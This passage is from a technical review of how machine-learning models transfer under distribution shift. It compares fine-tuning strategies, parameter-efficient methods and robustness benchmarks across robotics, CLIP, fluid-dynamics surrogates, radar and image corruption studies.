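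Training only the first layer raises b₂ to 1, which makes the network correct everywhere. Training all the layers by gradient descent in small steps raises v and b₂ together until their product is 1, at v = 1.27 and b₂ = 0.79. This fits the sample perfectly but overstates the effect of x₁ by 27%. A larger sample that included other values of x₁ would correct this. On corrupted images, Lee and colleagues likewise found that the advantage of training only the first block shrank as they added target examples.

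Which layer to train depends on how a transformation is applied, as well as on its type. Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2024), in *Seq-to-Final*, built a benchmark of synthetic shifts using the same scheme. Rotating every image by 30 degrees counts as a change to the input, which early layers can usually correct. They also rotated some classes clockwise and others anticlockwise. No fixed correction to the inputs can undo this, because the direction depends on the label the network has to predict. They expected this shift to require larger changes to the model.

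### Robots that face one shift at a time

*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to networks that control robot arms. In these networks, a vision encoder processes camera images, a language model processes a written instruction, and an action head produces the arm's movements.

The researchers varied one aspect of a simulated task at a time, fine-tuned one part of the network while freezing the others, and measured how much that part's weights changed relative to their original size.

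| Shift | Change | Part whose weights moved most |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Tint, contrast and noise in the images | Vision encoder |
| Instruction | The same command in other words | Language model |
| New object | Different shape, material and colour | Vision encoder and action head |
| Spatial | Clutter and partly hidden objects | Action head |

The pattern was the same in all five networks, which had 93 million to 7 billion weights. How much a module's weights move is only indirect evidence that it needs to adapt, since a large module may move a lot to compensate for a fault elsewhere. But the parts that moved more also tended to restore more of the robot's success when trained alone.

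Syed and colleagues used this pattern to decide where to put LoRA weights. Their method uses ten unlabelled target observations to estimate how much each part of the network needs to change, then adds weights in proportion. On a real robot arm given reworded instructions, the method put all the added weights in the later layers of the language model. The robot succeeded in 21 of 30 trials, compared with 22 for full fine-tuning and 7 when a similar number of added weights was spread evenly over the network.

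Concentrating adaptation on one part of the network works poorly when several shifts occur together. The next table gives success rates for one of the networks, OpenVLA-OFT, in simulations that combined all four shifts.

| What they trained | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.4% |
| LoRA in the most affected part only | 56.1% |
| LoRA spread evenly | 62.4% |
| LoRA in proportion to estimated need | 73.4% |
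| All weights | 74.6% |

The three LoRA versions had about the same number of trainable weights. Adapting the vision encoder doesn't help with a reworded instruction, so a version that puts all its trainable weights there leaves part of the shift uncorrected.

Even the same kind of shift can affect different layers depending on its details. In simulation, the spatial shift left the target object visible and mainly required the arm to move differently. On the real robot, the shift hid part of the object. Both the middle and later vision layers then needed to change, and no way of distributing the LoRA weights did significantly better than the others.

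### When rescaling the features is enough

Many networks contain normalisation layers, which standardise each feature and then apply a learned scale and offset. Training only these layers can change a feature's strength or average value, but it cannot directly create new combinations of features. It should therefore suit shifts that change the size of features but not their meaning.

*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this. CLIP is a network that represents an image and the names of the possible classes as vectors, then picks the class whose vector, or prototype, is closest to the image's. The paper compares more than 20 ways to adapt CLIP during use, using unlabeled target images. The table gives average accuracy for a few of them.

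| Method | What it updates | Natural shifts | Specialised classes | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | Nothing | 57.2% | 63.8% | 25.5% |
| TPS | Class prototypes | 63.0% | 65.2% | 27.4% |
| OnZeta | A running estimate of the class proportions | 59.9% | 69.4% | 29.4% |
| Tent | Normalisation layers | 57.6% | 64.3% | 26.9% |
| DeYO | Normalisation layers | 57.9% | 64.3% | 35.0% |

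A different method works best for each kind of shift. Huang and colleagues explain that noise and blur disturb the statistics that normalisation layers control, while natural shifts, such as sketches and artistic renderings of familiar objects, require a small adjustment to how images are matched with class names. For specialised classes, such as aircraft models and flower species, methods that accumulate information from many test images can learn how the new classes are distributed.

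The gain from adaptation depends heavily on which images a method learns from, as well as on which layers it updates. Tent and DeYO both update normalisation layers and make the network's predictions more confident, but on corruptions Tent gains 1.4 points and DeYO 9.5. DeYO is more selective about which images it learns from, which matters because, without labels, a confident mistake pushes the weights in the wrong direction.

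Such mistakes can also build up. Lee and colleagues adapted a network to corrupted ImageNet images without labels, keeping the changes from one image to the next. When they updated all layers, accuracy fell from 46.5% to 1.8%. When they updated only the first block, it rose to 49.0%. Freezing most of the network therefore helps more here than it would with reliable labels.

Rescaling failed in a study of airflow. In *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?*, Pochinapeddi, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 254,909 simulations of air flowing around one family of wing sections, or airfoils. They then used 1,000 labelled simulations to adapt it to another family. One target used the same physical model as the source. The other also modelled the transition from smooth to turbulent flow, so the same airfoil could have a different flow field.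 The table shows the error in predicted lift.

| What they trained | New shapes | New shapes and new physics |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, from scratch | 0.0537 | 0.0605 |
| Normalisation and output layers (0.05% of weights) | 0.0566 | 0.0602 |
| Small added modules (5% more weights) | 0.0412 | 0.0487 |
| The second half of the network, the decoder | 0.0399 | 0.0493 |
| Everything, from the pretrained weights | 0.0387 | 0.0478 |

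Updating only the normalisation and output layers was no better than discarding the source model. The pretrained features were still valuable, though. Small modules added to the frozen pretrained network recovered 83% of the benefit of full fine-tuning on the new shapes. The same modules added to a frozen network with random weights gave an error of 0.1117, so they could not have solved the task alone.

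These results are compatible with those for CLIP. A blurred photograph of a dog contains the same object as the original, so restoring the scale of the features can be enough, but a new family of airfoils produces new flow patterns, and predicting them takes new combinations of features. The airfoil results do not show whether early or late layers matter more, because no version in the comparison trained only the first half of the network. Each strategy also had only one run per setting, so the small gap between the added modules and the decoder is weak evidence that either is better.

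### Which data did the network learn from?

Full fine-tuning did best on the airfoils, but it failed badly in a study of radar. Chelouche, Dobias and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Self-Supervised Vision Backbones...*, classified activities such as walking and sitting down from radar signals displayed as images. They prepared three versions of DINOv3, a network pretrained on ordinary photographs without labels: one left frozen, one with all its weights fine-tuned on source radar data, and one with about 3% of its weights trained on the same data using PiSSA, a variant of LoRA.

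They then froze all three networks and fitted a linear classifier to ten target examples per activity.

| Change from source to target | Full fine-tuning | Frozen | Parameter-efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger to older people | 82.1% | 64.7% | 77.5% |
| Moving towards or away from the radar to moving across it | 81.4% | 38.2% | 83.6% |
| Another dataset, with a different radar, people and rooms | 30.9% | 63.9% | 66.9% |

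On the other dataset, always guessing the most common activity would give 29.4% accuracy, so the fully tuned network was almost useless there. Parameter-efficient tuning is the only approach that avoids both failures.

The frozen network was not trained on the source radar data, so it is a baseline for measuring transfer. Full fine-tuning on the source raised accuracy by 17 points under the age shift and by 43 under the change of direction, but lowered it by 33 points on the other dataset, which is severe negative transfer. Parameter-efficient tuning on the source raised accuracy in all three cases, but by only 3 points on the other dataset.

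The shift also cannot explain why the frozen network scored 38.2% in one row and 63.9% in another, because its accuracy depends only on the target task. Its features, learned from photographs, worked poorly on the test with a new direction. That test was harder because it had nine activities to tell apart, compared with five in the test on another dataset, and because movement across the beam produces a weaker pattern in the radar signal.

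All the tuning in the radar study used source data, so its results provide little evidence about full fine-tuning on the target itself. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, tested that case on ten image datasets. They drew 600 small tasks from each, with at most ten labelled images per class. Full fine-tuning did not collapse even with so few examples. With only CLIP's image encoder, it averaged 81.0% accuracy, compared with 77.2% for linear probing and between 81.2% and 82.3% for seven parameter-efficient methods.

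When Luo and colleagues used CLIP's image and text encoders together, full fine-tuning reached 82.7%, while six methods designed for such models scored 80.1% to 81.5%. Most of those methods learn a few extra inputs called prompts. Luo and colleagues write that full fine-tuning consistently outperforms parameter-efficient tuning, but their figures support this only for the model with both encoders. In a direct comparison over 6,000 tasks, LoRA beat full fine-tuning by 0.85 points. The choice of pretrained network mattered far more, with averages under full fine-tuning ranging from 68.9% to 85.3%.

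Results on the same benchmark give some support for matching the trained layers to the kind of shift. On a dataset of fungi, most of which have rare Latin names, training only the text encoder gave 62.5%, while training only the image encoder gave 52.7%. On satellite images, which have ordinary class names but look unlike most photographs, training only the image encoder did better, with 89.9% compared with 85.6%. But the two did equally well on plant diseases, whose class names are also unusual.

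Studies may disagree about full fine-tuning largely because, in some of them, the data shifted again after adaptation. In the airfoil study, where full fine-tuning was best, the tuning and test data differed only in the individual shapes. In the radar study, the data shifted again after tuning. Syed and colleagues saw the same contrast on their robot. After 20 demonstrations under new lighting, the fully tuned network succeeded in 25 of 30 trials. When they also changed the background, it succeeded in 9, compared with 16 for LoRA spread evenly and 23 for LoRA allocated in proportion to estimated need.

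When training stops also matters. In simulation, Syed and colleagues kept the version of each network that did best on held-out demonstrations, and full fine-tuning did slightly better than the other methods. On the real robot, they stopped every method after ten passes through the data, which may have been too many for full fine-tuning. Luo and colleagues averaged the predictions from several learning rates and training lengths, because ten images per class are too few to choose a single setting reliably.

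A further shift does not explain Lee and colleagues' results, since they tuned and tested on the same target distribution and tuning a single block still beat full fine-tuning. But most of their shifts changed only one thing, which is when freezing the other layers does the least harm. They also used held-out target labels to choose the best block. Outside CIFAR-Flip, that block beat full fine-tuning by 0.4 to 4 points on the seven main datasets.

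### The effect of more target data

The benefit of pretraining can shrink at different rates for different shifts as the target sample grows. With 1,000 target simulations, Pochinapeddi and colleagues' pretrained network was as accurate on the new airfoil shapes as a network trained from scratch on 3.25 times as many. When the physics also changed, the factor was 2.58. With 5,000 simulations, the order reversed: the factor was 1.56 for new shapes alone and 1.86 when the physics also changed. Which shift is worse for transfer can therefore depend on the size of the target sample, even for one network and one method.

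The gain also depended on which simulations were in the sample. The figures above come from samples that covered many flight conditions for relatively few airfoils. When the researchers spread 1,000 simulations over as many airfoils as possible, the factor for new shapes rose to 4.0, while the factor for new shapes and new physics hardly changed, at 2.7. The pretrained network had already learned a lot about flight conditions, so examples of new shapes helped it more.

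With all the available target data, about 36,000 simulations, pretraining no longer made much difference on the new shapes. The lift error was 0.0262 with pretraining and 0.0266 without.

By contrast, pretraining often did harm in *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics* (Nerrise, Busch and colleagues, 2026). The researchers adapted five networks trained on 436 simulations of air flowing around road cars to four other collections of vehicle simulations. With ten simulations from the target collection, full fine-tuning beat training from scratch in only 17 of 40 comparisons. The table shows the error in surface pressure for one target, a set of sport utility vehicles.

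| Network | 10 simulations: from scratch / fine-tuned | 40 simulations: from scratch / fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Transolver | 0.103 / 0.097 | 0.056 / 0.068 |
| GeoTransolver | 0.067 / 0.081 | 0.052 / 0.058 |
| DoMINO | 0.134 / 0.119 | 0.081 / 0.091 |
| X-MeshGraphNet | 0.103 / 0.117 | 0.086 / 0.092 |
| GINO | 0.221 / 0.239 | 0.179 / 0.209 |

Fine-tuning helped two of the five networks with 10 simulations and none with 40. Every network improved with more data, but those trained from scratch improved more in most cases. For Transolver and DoMINO, positive transfer turned into negative transfer, as it did for STRUT on the blurred digits.

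More data does not always have this effect. On another target, production-style cars, GeoTransolver's error was slightly higher with fine-tuning than with training from scratch at 10 simulations (0.205 versus 0.202), but lower at 80 (0.162 versus 0.172). The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the network's design. On simplified square-backed vehicles, with 10 simulations, fine-tuning cut Transolver's error from 0.427 to 0.255 but raised GeoTransolver's from 0.173 to 0.244.

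The airfoil network had almost 600 times as many source simulations as the vehicle network, and its source and target data covered the same range of speeds and angles. The vehicle collections came from different research groups and differed in scale, air speed, simulation software and turbulence modelling. Pretraining may have been more useful for airfoils because there was more source data or because the source and target were more alike, but no experiment tested the two explanations separately.

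Similar shapes were not enough to make transfer work. The sport utility vehicles were much closer in shape to the source cars than two sets of simplified vehicles were, but fine-tuning beat training from scratch about as rarely on them. Nerrise and colleagues derive a bound that allows for this. For a network with fixed weights,

|target error − weighted source error| ≤ L·W + δ.

W is the distance between the target shapes and the source shapes, with more weight on source shapes that resemble the target. L is the fastest rate at which the network's expected target error can change with shape. The last term, δ, is the largest difference in expected error between source and target for the same shape. Finding source cars that look more like the target reduces W, but not the effect of a change in the physics or the simulation software, which is included in δ.

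Fine-tuning also reduced the networks' accuracy on the original cars. Adapting Transolver to the production-style cars with ten simulations raised its pressure error on the original cars from 0.042 to 0.350. Nerrise and colleagues reduced this error to 0.096, with no loss of accuracy on the production-style cars, by mixing source simulations into the training and ignoring any source update that conflicted with the target data. Like importance weighting, this method needs the source data.

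## Do results on synthetic shifts carry over to real ones?

The vehicle simulations differed in scale, air speed and software all at once, and nobody had designed those differences as a test. In the box tasks, Segev and colleagues changed one known factor at a time. They also ran the same three methods on other datasets, so we can check whether the box results would have predicted the results on those datasets.

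### The same methods on digits, mushrooms and wine

Two of the digit tasks look like larger versions of box tasks. One of them, transferring from 6s to 9s, resembles an axis swap. SER has a lower error than STRUT on this digit task (2.9% against 5.4%), but STRUT had the lower error on the cube's axis swap.

The other error rates on this task suggest why. Source and target seem to contain the same images, with all ten digits about equally common, and only the labels differ. A perfect detector of 6s would then be wrong about every 6 and every 9, or about 20% of the images, which is close to the measured source-only error of 19.9%. Relabelling the leaves lowers the error to 10.0%, the same as never predicting a 9. The tree was built to find 6s, not to separate 9s from the other eight digits, so 9s are probably a minority in every leaf.

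SER can learn to recognise 9s by growing a new tree inside each leaf. Its error is almost the same as the 3.0% of a forest trained from scratch, so the source forest probably contributes little to SER's lead over STRUT.

The second task, inversion, reverses the brightness of the pixels, unlike the box task of the same name, which swaps the labels. The table gives the errors for three target sample sizes.

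| Target sample | Target-only | Relabelling | STRUT | SER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 54.2% | 54.8% | 41.8% | 58.5% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 36.4% | 21.2% | 36.5% |
| 10% | 20.5% | 30.7% | 15.9% | 24.1% |

STRUT's error with the 5% sample is close to the target-only error with the 10% sample, so adding the source forest reduced error about as much as doubling the target data. SER had higher error than target-only training at every sample size. This difference between the methods could not be predicted from the box inversion, where they tie.

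When the source images are blurred, SER has lower error than STRUT at all three sample sizes (22.5% against 28.3% at the 5% sample size). This is also surprising, because every pixel keeps its place and meaning, which should suit STRUT. A likely reason is that blurring gives all 16 pixels in a block the same value, so a source tree needs to test only one of them. In a sharp image, that pixel no longer represents the whole block, and only SER can add tests on its neighbours.

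The remaining datasets contain unaltered data, but Segev and colleagues created two of the shifts, each by splitting a single dataset on one feature. They divided mushrooms by stalk shape, which puts different species in the two domains, and letters by a measure of their shape, which separates fonts. The target sample was 5% of the target data in each case.

| Source and target | Source-only | Target-only | STRUT | SER | MIX |
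|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms of different species | 15.2% | 0.5% | 1.9% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Letters in different fonts | 66.5% | 19.3% | 21.0% | 18.9% | 16.7% |
| Quality of white wines, then red | 66.6% | 45.5% | 46.6% | 45.8% | 45.0% |
| Digits from MNIST, then from a US post office | 13.5% | 14.9% | 15.6% | 13.5% | 13.3% |
| Minefields with and without foliage | 52.4% | 41.0% | 40.4% | 40.7% | 40.4% |
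| Amazon product photos, then webcam images | 62.2% | 74.6% | 71.3% | 62.0% | 64.6% |
| Caltech photos, then webcam images | 65.1% | 74.6% | 71.3% | 63.3% | 64.6% |
| Activities of one person, then another | 15.1% | 16.2% | 14.6% | 13.9% | 13.8% |

The minefield and activity rows give the average of the per-class error rates, because some classes are rare. The activity row is for the median case among 30 pairs of people.

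Transfer often improved little on the better of two baselines, the unadapted source forest and a forest trained only on the target sample. On the mushrooms, the target-only forest was already right 99.5% of the time. On wine, the source forest did poorly, and all three adapted forests scored within about a point of the target-only forest. On the post-office digits and webcam images, the source forest beat the target-only forest, and adaptation hardly improved it. On the Amazon images, MIX was 2.4 points worse than the source forest, although Segev and colleagues write that it continuously outperformed that baseline. MIX beat the better baseline by more than one point on only two of the eight datasets, the letters and the activities.

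Based on the box tasks, Segev and colleagues expected STRUT to do well when features keep their meaning. The mushroom, letter, wine, minefield and activity data all have the same measurements in both domains, so STRUT should have the advantage on all five. SER has the lower error on four, and the 0.3-point difference on the minefields is smaller than the uncertainty Segev and colleagues report. The mushrooms are not quite a fair test, because their features are categories such as odour and colour. This leaves STRUT with no thresholds to move, and its error is close to the 2.1% from relabelling alone. Even without the mushrooms, the expectation is wrong for three of the four remaining datasets.

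One box result did carry over. MIX was never the worst of the three methods, either in the cube or here. That is useful to someone who cannot tell in advance what kind of shift a new dataset contains.

### Robustness beyond ordinary accuracy

Eight datasets and three methods provide limited evidence. Image classification allows a larger test, because researchers have trained hundreds of models on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 models in 213 test conditions. None of the models received target labels, so the results concern source-only error and do not directly measure the effect of adaptation.

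The synthetic shifts included noise, blur, simulated weather and adversarial examples, which are images with small changes chosen to cause mistakes. The natural shifts used unmodified images. Researchers built one of these test sets, ImageNetV2, by repeating the procedure used to create the original ImageNet test set. Another, ObjectNet, shows objects in a variety of scenes.

Comparing raw target accuracies would be misleading, because a model that is better on the source is usually better on the target too. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve β to the 78 models with ordinary training. For a source accuracy x, β(x) is the target accuracy that one would expect. The effective robustness of a model f is the amount by which it exceeds this expectation:

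ρ(f) = target accuracy of f − β(source accuracy of f).

Suppose one model scores 80% on the source and 75% on the target, another scores 90% and 76%, and ordinary models with those source accuracies score 70% and 80% on the target. The first model then has an effective robustness of +5 points and the second −4, although the second is more accurate on both source and target. Taori and colleagues also define relative robustness, the change in target accuracy from adding a technique to a model. A technique can raise effective robustness and lower relative robustness if it lowers source accuracy enough, so a useful technique should raise both measures.

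Many models had high effective robustness to corruptions but almost none on ImageNetV2. Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks. These correlations may be low partly because effective robustness on ImageNetV2 varied so little, from about −1 to 2 points. But Taori and colleagues reached similar conclusions on the other natural shifts.

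Training on much more data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, but it did not help reliably. A network trained on 11,000 image classes gained 2.1 points of effective robustness on ImageNetV2, while one trained on 300 million images lost 0.2 points.

The benefits of training on synthetic shifts did sometimes carry over to particular natural ones. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renderings of familiar objects, combining two methods that distort the training images raised effective robustness by 11.2 points. Networks trained against adversarial attacks were unusually consistent across neighbouring frames of a video, with an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one dataset. However, this training lowered their accuracy, and their average relative robustness on that dataset was −8.5 points.

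Robustness to certain corruptions, such as blur and brightness changes, also tracked robustness to some natural shifts better than average robustness over all corruptions did. But training on blurred or brightened images didn't give models substantial effective robustness to those shifts. A synthetic test can therefore be a fair indicator of robustness to a natural shift even if training on the same corruption does little to improve it.

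### When source accuracy predicts target accuracy

Effective robustness depends on how well β fits. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained thousands of models, including neural networks, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers, and plotted each model's target accuracy against its source accuracy. On many shifts, the points fall close to a straight line when both accuracies are transformed by Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The table gives R², the share of the variation that the line explains. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes.

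| Source and target | Kind of shift | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and a newly collected version | Natural | 0.997 |
| ImageNet and ImageNetV2 | Natural | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 and the same images with artificial fog | Synthetic | 0.990 |
| Satellite images from earlier and later years | Natural | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras in different places, pretrained networks | Natural | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras in different places, training from scratch | Natural | 0.536 |
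| CIFAR-10 and the same images with Gaussian noise | Synthetic | 0.44 |

Whether a shift is synthetic or natural does not explain how tight its line is. Artificial fog gives as tight a line as a new test set, while Gaussian noise, about the simplest shift to define, gives the loosest in the table. Tissue images from different hospitals, a natural shift, also give a loose line. Models with 95% accuracy on the source hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% on a new one.

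Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple model. Two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, are equally common, and the inputs of each class follow a normal distribution with mean yμ and standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier predicts the sign of θᵀx, where θ has length 1. Its accuracy is Φ(θᵀμ/σ). In the target, the mean becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction (β is a number here, not the curve above), and the standard deviation becomes γσ. Substituting these values gives

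Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + β θᵀΔ/(γσ).

In d dimensions, the overlap θᵀΔ between a fixed direction and a random one is typically about 1/√d, so with many features the last term is close to zero and every classifier falls on one line of slope α/γ. With a slope of 0.7, a source accuracy of 80% corresponds to a target accuracy of 72%, and 95% corresponds to 88%. The argument requires the classifier to be independent of Δ. Pretraining on other data can break that condition, which may be why some pretrained models fall off the line.

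The same reasoning shows how Gaussian noise can scatter the points. Suppose one feature has class means of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has means of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A classifier that uses either feature alone is right 84% of the time. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to both features lowers the first classifier's accuracy to 81% and the second's to 58%. Two models with equal source accuracy can therefore lose very different amounts of accuracy under the same noise, depending on whether they rely on features that vary a lot or a little.

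If the noise is instead proportional to each feature's spread, both classifiers lose the same amount. Miller and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with noise that had the same covariance as the images, and R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

These results limit what a synthetic test can add for models that will not be adapted. If the models fall close to a line when their accuracy under a natural shift is plotted against source accuracy, source accuracy already ranks them, and estimating the line's slope requires target labels. A synthetic test might add something when the models are more scattered around the line, but the synthetic shift may not separate the same models as the natural one.

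### Looking for better proxies

Several corruptions in a standard list are similar, so averaging over the list gives some kinds of damage more weight than others. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) addresses this by sorting corruptions into categories according to how much they overlap. It identifies three properties that matter in a benchmark: how many categories it covers, how evenly it covers them and how many corruptions it contains. The resulting benchmark, ImageNet-Syn2Nat, is a set of corruptions chosen to predict performance on natural shifts.

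*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result for semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel in an image. It compares how models trained on street scenes in good conditions score on artificially corrupted scenes and on photographs taken at night and in real fog, rain and snow. The average score over 15 corruptions correlated at 0.759 with the score in real bad conditions, and the paper concludes that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy.

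| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

That conclusion is too strong. Scores on artificial frost correlate more strongly with scores on real fog than scores on artificial fog do, so a corruption's name is a poor guide to what it predicts. The brightness corruption makes images lighter, which makes it an odd stand-in for night. More importantly, Agnihotri and colleagues correlate raw scores. A better model tends to score higher on both tests, so the correlation could be high even if neither test measured anything beyond general quality. Their 0.759 and the 0.24 reported by Taori and colleagues measure different things, so both can be correct.

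*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) also shows this mismatch. Its vision transformers rank differently on ImageNet-C, the standard set of corrupted ImageNet images, than they do under natural shifts. On ImageNet-C, a fine-tuned network scored 75.5%, a network trained from scratch scored 72.2%, and networks trained to imitate another network's attention patterns scored 70.7% to 71.2%. This is weak evidence because the fine-tuned and from-scratch networks had only one training run each, but it agrees with the 2020 study.

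### Old corruptions in new training data

A corruption tests how a model handles unfamiliar images only if the training data did not contain that corruption. This was a safe assumption for models trained on ImageNet, whose photographs are mostly clean. Newer models are trained on images from across the web, many of which are blurred, noisy or heavily compressed.

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a large public collection of web images, and easily found examples resembling the corruptions in ImageNet-C. A model may therefore be accurate on blurred images because it saw many of them in training. In that case, the support of the source has grown to include the target.

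The researchers designed six image distortions that should be rare even on the web. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of small unrelated pictures, another covers it with stickers, and a third breaks it into bent vertical lines. Each distortion has five levels of intensity. To check that the distorted images were less familiar than ImageNet-C, they measured how far each test set's features were from those of LAION. The distance was about 70 for the new distortions and 40 for ImageNet-C. The new test also separated models better. The accuracies of nine models pretrained on LAION had a standard deviation of about 27 points, compared with about 10 on other common tests.

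Some distortions might destroy the information needed to recognise the object. To test this, Li and colleagues fine-tuned one network on 336,000 images with the same distortions.

| Distortion | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Glitches | 69.8% | 96.8% |
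| Checkerboard of light and dark | 88.2% | 97.8% |

This is one of the few results in these image studies that concerns adapted models. Vertical lines reduced the network's accuracy more than geometric shapes did before fine-tuning, but less afterwards. As with the boxes, the error of an unadapted model does not determine the error that remains after adaptation. But the fine-tuning used 336,000 labelled images, far more than model transfer usually has, so the figures show roughly how much accuracy is recoverable, and a few hundred examples would probably recover less.

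The distortions are new, but hardly anyone needs a model to recognise a dog under a layer of stickers. Li and colleagues intend them to represent any kind of input that was absent from a model's training data. The benchmark was not designed to test whether a model that performs well on images with stickers also performs well on data from an unfamiliar hospital.

### Realistic shifts in graded amounts

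Image generators offer a compromise, since they can produce realistic snow and still let the researcher control the amount. For *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate set of LoRA weights for each combination of object class and shift, such as a particular animal in heavy snow. They set the severity by multiplying these added weights by a scale s before generating an image. At s = 0 the image is unchanged, and larger values add more snow. The benchmark has 192,168 images covering 14 shifts, six involving weather or airborne dust and eight involving artistic style.

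Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers and found that the best model can depend on how severe the shift is. For the painting style, the vision transformer ViT did better than the other architectures when the shift was mild and worse when it was strong, while for the cartoon style the ranking was the same at every severity. A test at a single severity could therefore lead someone to choose the wrong model, even if it used the right kind of shift.

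They also recorded the failure point of each image, the lowest severity at which a model misclassifies it. Failures accumulated gradually under snow, but many occurred at once under the cartoon style, at a scale of about 1.5. This may be because ImageNet has a "comic book" class, so a sufficiently cartoonish animal starts to look like an example of that class.

Dünkel and colleagues compared their generated images with real ones by training a network on OOD-CV, a dataset of photographs with labels for individual weather conditions. The network's accuracy on the generated images stayed near 95% up to a scale of 1.5 and fell at 2.0 and above, most of all for fog. Even at the strongest setting in this comparison, it remained higher than on the real photographs. The gap has several possible explanations, which the comparison cannot separate. Dünkel and colleagues suspect that the real photographs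 also differ in quality, size and noise, so weather explains only part of the loss in accuracy. Generated fog may also be easier to see through than real fog, and their filter for faulty images, which wrongly rejected 12% of the valid ones in a labelled sample, may have removed some hard cases.

Fine-tuning a network on the generated images improved its performance on ImageNet-R by more than 10%, which is some direct evidence that results on synthetic shifts carry over to real ones. However, the test favoured carry-over because eight of the 14 synthetic shifts imitate styles found in ImageNet-R.

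A generated image can also be hard to classify because it is generated. *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (2026) checks for this by generating plain pictures of each ImageNet class, without the edits meant to make them difficult. Accuracy stayed the same or rose on the plain pictures but fell on the edited ones, so the edits caused the drop. Some generators may fail this check. In CNS-Bench, a standard network classified only 68% of plain generated images correctly, and 74% after Dünkel and colleagues tuned the generator to imitate ImageNet more closely.

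### What a known transformation makes possible

The best argument for synthetic shifts is that they can show why an error occurs. When MIX barely beats a new forest on red wine, the cause could be the wines, the people who rated them or too few target examples. When STRUT fails on a rotated box, there are far fewer possible causes. In their noise experiment, for example, Miller and colleagues could change the covariance of the noise and nothing else, which they couldn't have done with a collection of hospital slides.

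Researchers can also control how severe a synthetic shift is, so they can find the point where a method breaks down. The labels can be exact too. In the cube, a formula labels every point and gives the source-only error of a perfect model. For natural test sets, people need to check the labels, because otherwise a drop in accuracy might come from labeling mistakes.

However, researchers have to choose the transformations for a synthetic shift, and they may leave out the ones that matter in practice. They may also train models specifically for a popular benchmark. Li and colleagues cite earlier work which found that some robustness methods did well on ImageNet-C because the distortions they used in training resembled those in the test. Even without such training, a result may depend on incidental details of the synthetic task. The cube has three features, all of them relevant, and one compact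 positive region, so how SER and STRUT rank on it may depend on those details as much as on the kind of shift.

Synthetic shifts can help researchers choose which images to test under real shifts, even if they do not predict how a whole model will perform. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found them useful for this in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*. Their real test was to photograph images on a screen or in print and see whether a classifier still recognised them, which takes time and equipment. They first applied nine corruptions at two severities to each image that the classifier got right, and averaged the probability it gave to the correct class. A low average marked the image as risky.

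They did this for 44 classifiers. The table shows how many of the real failures one would find under mild conditions by photographing only the riskiest 20% of images.

| How to choose the images | Failures found, screen | Failures found, print |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest confidence on the original image | 58% | 36% |
| Lowest average under small geometric and brightness changes | 60% | 37% |
| Lowest average under corruptions | 67% | 45% |

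The gain over ordinary confidence is moderate, but it appeared for all 44 classifiers on both kinds of photograph. It also depends on each image having its own score. When Wei and colleagues gave each image the score of another image from the same class, the ranking became little better than chance.

Predicting the accuracy of whole models was less successful. Wei and colleagues took a prediction that used accuracy on clean and corrupted images and added measures of how each image's result changed under corruption. This reduced the prediction's average error by 1.1 percentage points, from 3.35, for printed images, but made the prediction slightly worse for images on a screen. The image scores also barely separated the images that would fail from those that would not under the most extreme print conditions, where average accuracy was below 20%.

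## What do real shifts consist of, and can a loss of accuracy be traced to one kind?

Real shifts usually change several things at once. When the fraud-detection company took its model to a new bank, the transaction protocols, the customers and the frauds all differed. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) describes almost all real shifts as unknown mixtures of changes in P(x), P(y) and P(y|x).

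P(y|x) can change even when nothing about the underlying process does, because tables leave things out. If c is a variable that nobody recorded, then

P(y|x) = Σ_c P(y|x, c) P(c|x),

so a change in how common each value of c is will change P(y|x), even if P(y|x, c) is the same everywhere. Suppose that in two states 70% of people with a degree have a job, compared with 40% of people without one, and that a table records age but not education. In the first state, 20% of 40-year-olds have a degree, so 46% have a job and the best prediction for a 40-year-old is "not employed". In the second, 60% have a degree, 58% have a job, and the best prediction is "employed". To a model that sees only age, this is a concept shift.

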